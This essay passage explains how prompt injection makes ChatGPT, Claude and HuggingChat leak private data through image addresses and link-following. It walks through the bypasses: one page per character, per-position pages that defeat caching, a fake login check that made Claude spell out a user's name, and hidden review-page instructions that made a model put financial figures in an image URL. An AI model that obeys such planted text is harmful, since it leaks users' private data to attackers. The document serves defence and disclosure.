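OpenAI chose to keep external images in ChatGPT and check their addresses. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes the first version, from December 2023. Before the ChatGPT website displayed an image, it used an OpenAI server to check whether the address was safe. The server rejected an address that contained an email address, but its other results were hard to explain. Rehberger tried 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, and nine of them loaded. He used them to send the word "hi" to his own server, one letter at a time.

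The check ran only on the website, so ChatGPT's iPhone app was still vulnerable to the original attack. Rehberger later found other ways around the check, and OpenAI strengthened it around August 2025.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the company's current rule. OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that records public web addresses much as a search engine does and has no access to users' conversations. Before ChatGPT automatically loads an address, the system checks whether the crawler has recorded that exact address. If it has, ChatGPT can load it. If not, the system either tells the agent to try another website or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

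Under this rule, a user who asks for a photograph of a bird can see one from a public website if the crawler has already recorded the photograph's address. The rule also protects Alice, because the attacker's image address contains her name and phone number and nobody has published that address on the web. ChatGPT would therefore not load it without asking her.

OpenAI considered allowing well-known websites but decided this was not enough, because many of them can redirect a visitor elsewhere. An attacker could start from a trusted address and still receive the data. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings about harmless sites, and users might learn to click through them. They might do the same with OpenAI's own warnings. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* says the system may show users the information it would send, which at least gives them a chance to recognise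 private details such as their phone number.

The rule does not close the gap that Rehberger used in 2023. An attacker can publish a page for each letter and digit, wait for the crawler to record them, and have the model open them in an order that spells out private data. All the addresses are public, so each one passes the check.

Browsers make this a little harder, because they keep copies of what they have loaded and may not request the same address twice. If the attacker has one page per digit, Alice's phone number in the paper, 8532852883, might arrive as only 8, 5, 3 and 2. Embrace The Red suggests that OpenAI could stop an agent from visiting the same address more than once in a session. An attacker could get around this by publishing 100 pages, one for each digit in each of the ten positions, so that no page is needed twice. This could work, but it would be slow and conspicuous because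 a single phone number would take ten requests.

A similar attack worked against Claude in 2026. Anthropic had limited Claude's tool for opening web pages to addresses that the user had typed or that came from a search or a page the tool had already opened, so Claude could not make up an address containing private data. According to Willison, Ayush Paul got round this with a website that used a fake login check to get Claude to spell out the user's name by following links letter by letter. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem itself, and it stopped the tool from following links in the pages it opened.

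OpenAI now also lets users choose a stricter restriction. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a setting that limits web browsing to stored copies of pages and may stop ChatGPT from displaying images in its regular responses. The setting limits the ways data can get out, though hostile instructions can still reach the model. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed the setting when it began rolling out to personal accounts, including free ones, in June.

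An optional setting partly addresses the researchers' objection, since people who need all the tools can keep them. It probably would not have helped Alice, who had no reason to think she was in danger and so no reason to turn it on. The default matters more for someone like her. For a chatbot that only needs to display text, blocking external images is the simpler and safer default. An agent that has to open web pages needs something like OpenAI's check, though a patient attacker may still get small amounts of data past it.

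### The same leak in HuggingChat

More than a year after Mistral's fix, researchers were still finding products without either protection. In November 2025, Willison quoted a researcher who said Google had classed an image leak they reported in Antigravity, its coding tool, as intended behaviour. Google's page for people reporting flaws listed data leaks through prompt injection in Antigravity as a known issue that the company was working to fix.

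The security company PromptArmor found the leak in HuggingChat, an app from the AI company Hugging Face for chatting with different models. In PromptArmor's *HuggingFace Chat Exfiltrates Data*, a user uploads a file of confidential financial figures and adds a web page of customer reviews that contains hidden instructions. When the user asks how to win back a customer who left a bad review, the model writes a command to display an image whose web address contains the figures. The user's browser sends the figures to the attacker's server when it requests the image, which is a single pixel.

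Unlike Alice, this user never pastes a strange prompt. The model's reply does contain a clue, a statement that the unhappy reviewer needs to see a visual of the company's quarterly finances. By the time the user questions it, the browser may already have sent the figures.

PromptArmor reported the flaw to Hugging Face on December 1, 2025. Hugging Face's security team did not respond, so PromptArmor published the attack to warn users. It recommended that HuggingChat show the full address of an external image and ask for approval before loading it, and that Hugging Face set a strong Content Security Policy. Microsoft had used such a policy in Bing Chat in May 2023, and Anthropic had introduced a simpler form of the approval request that July.
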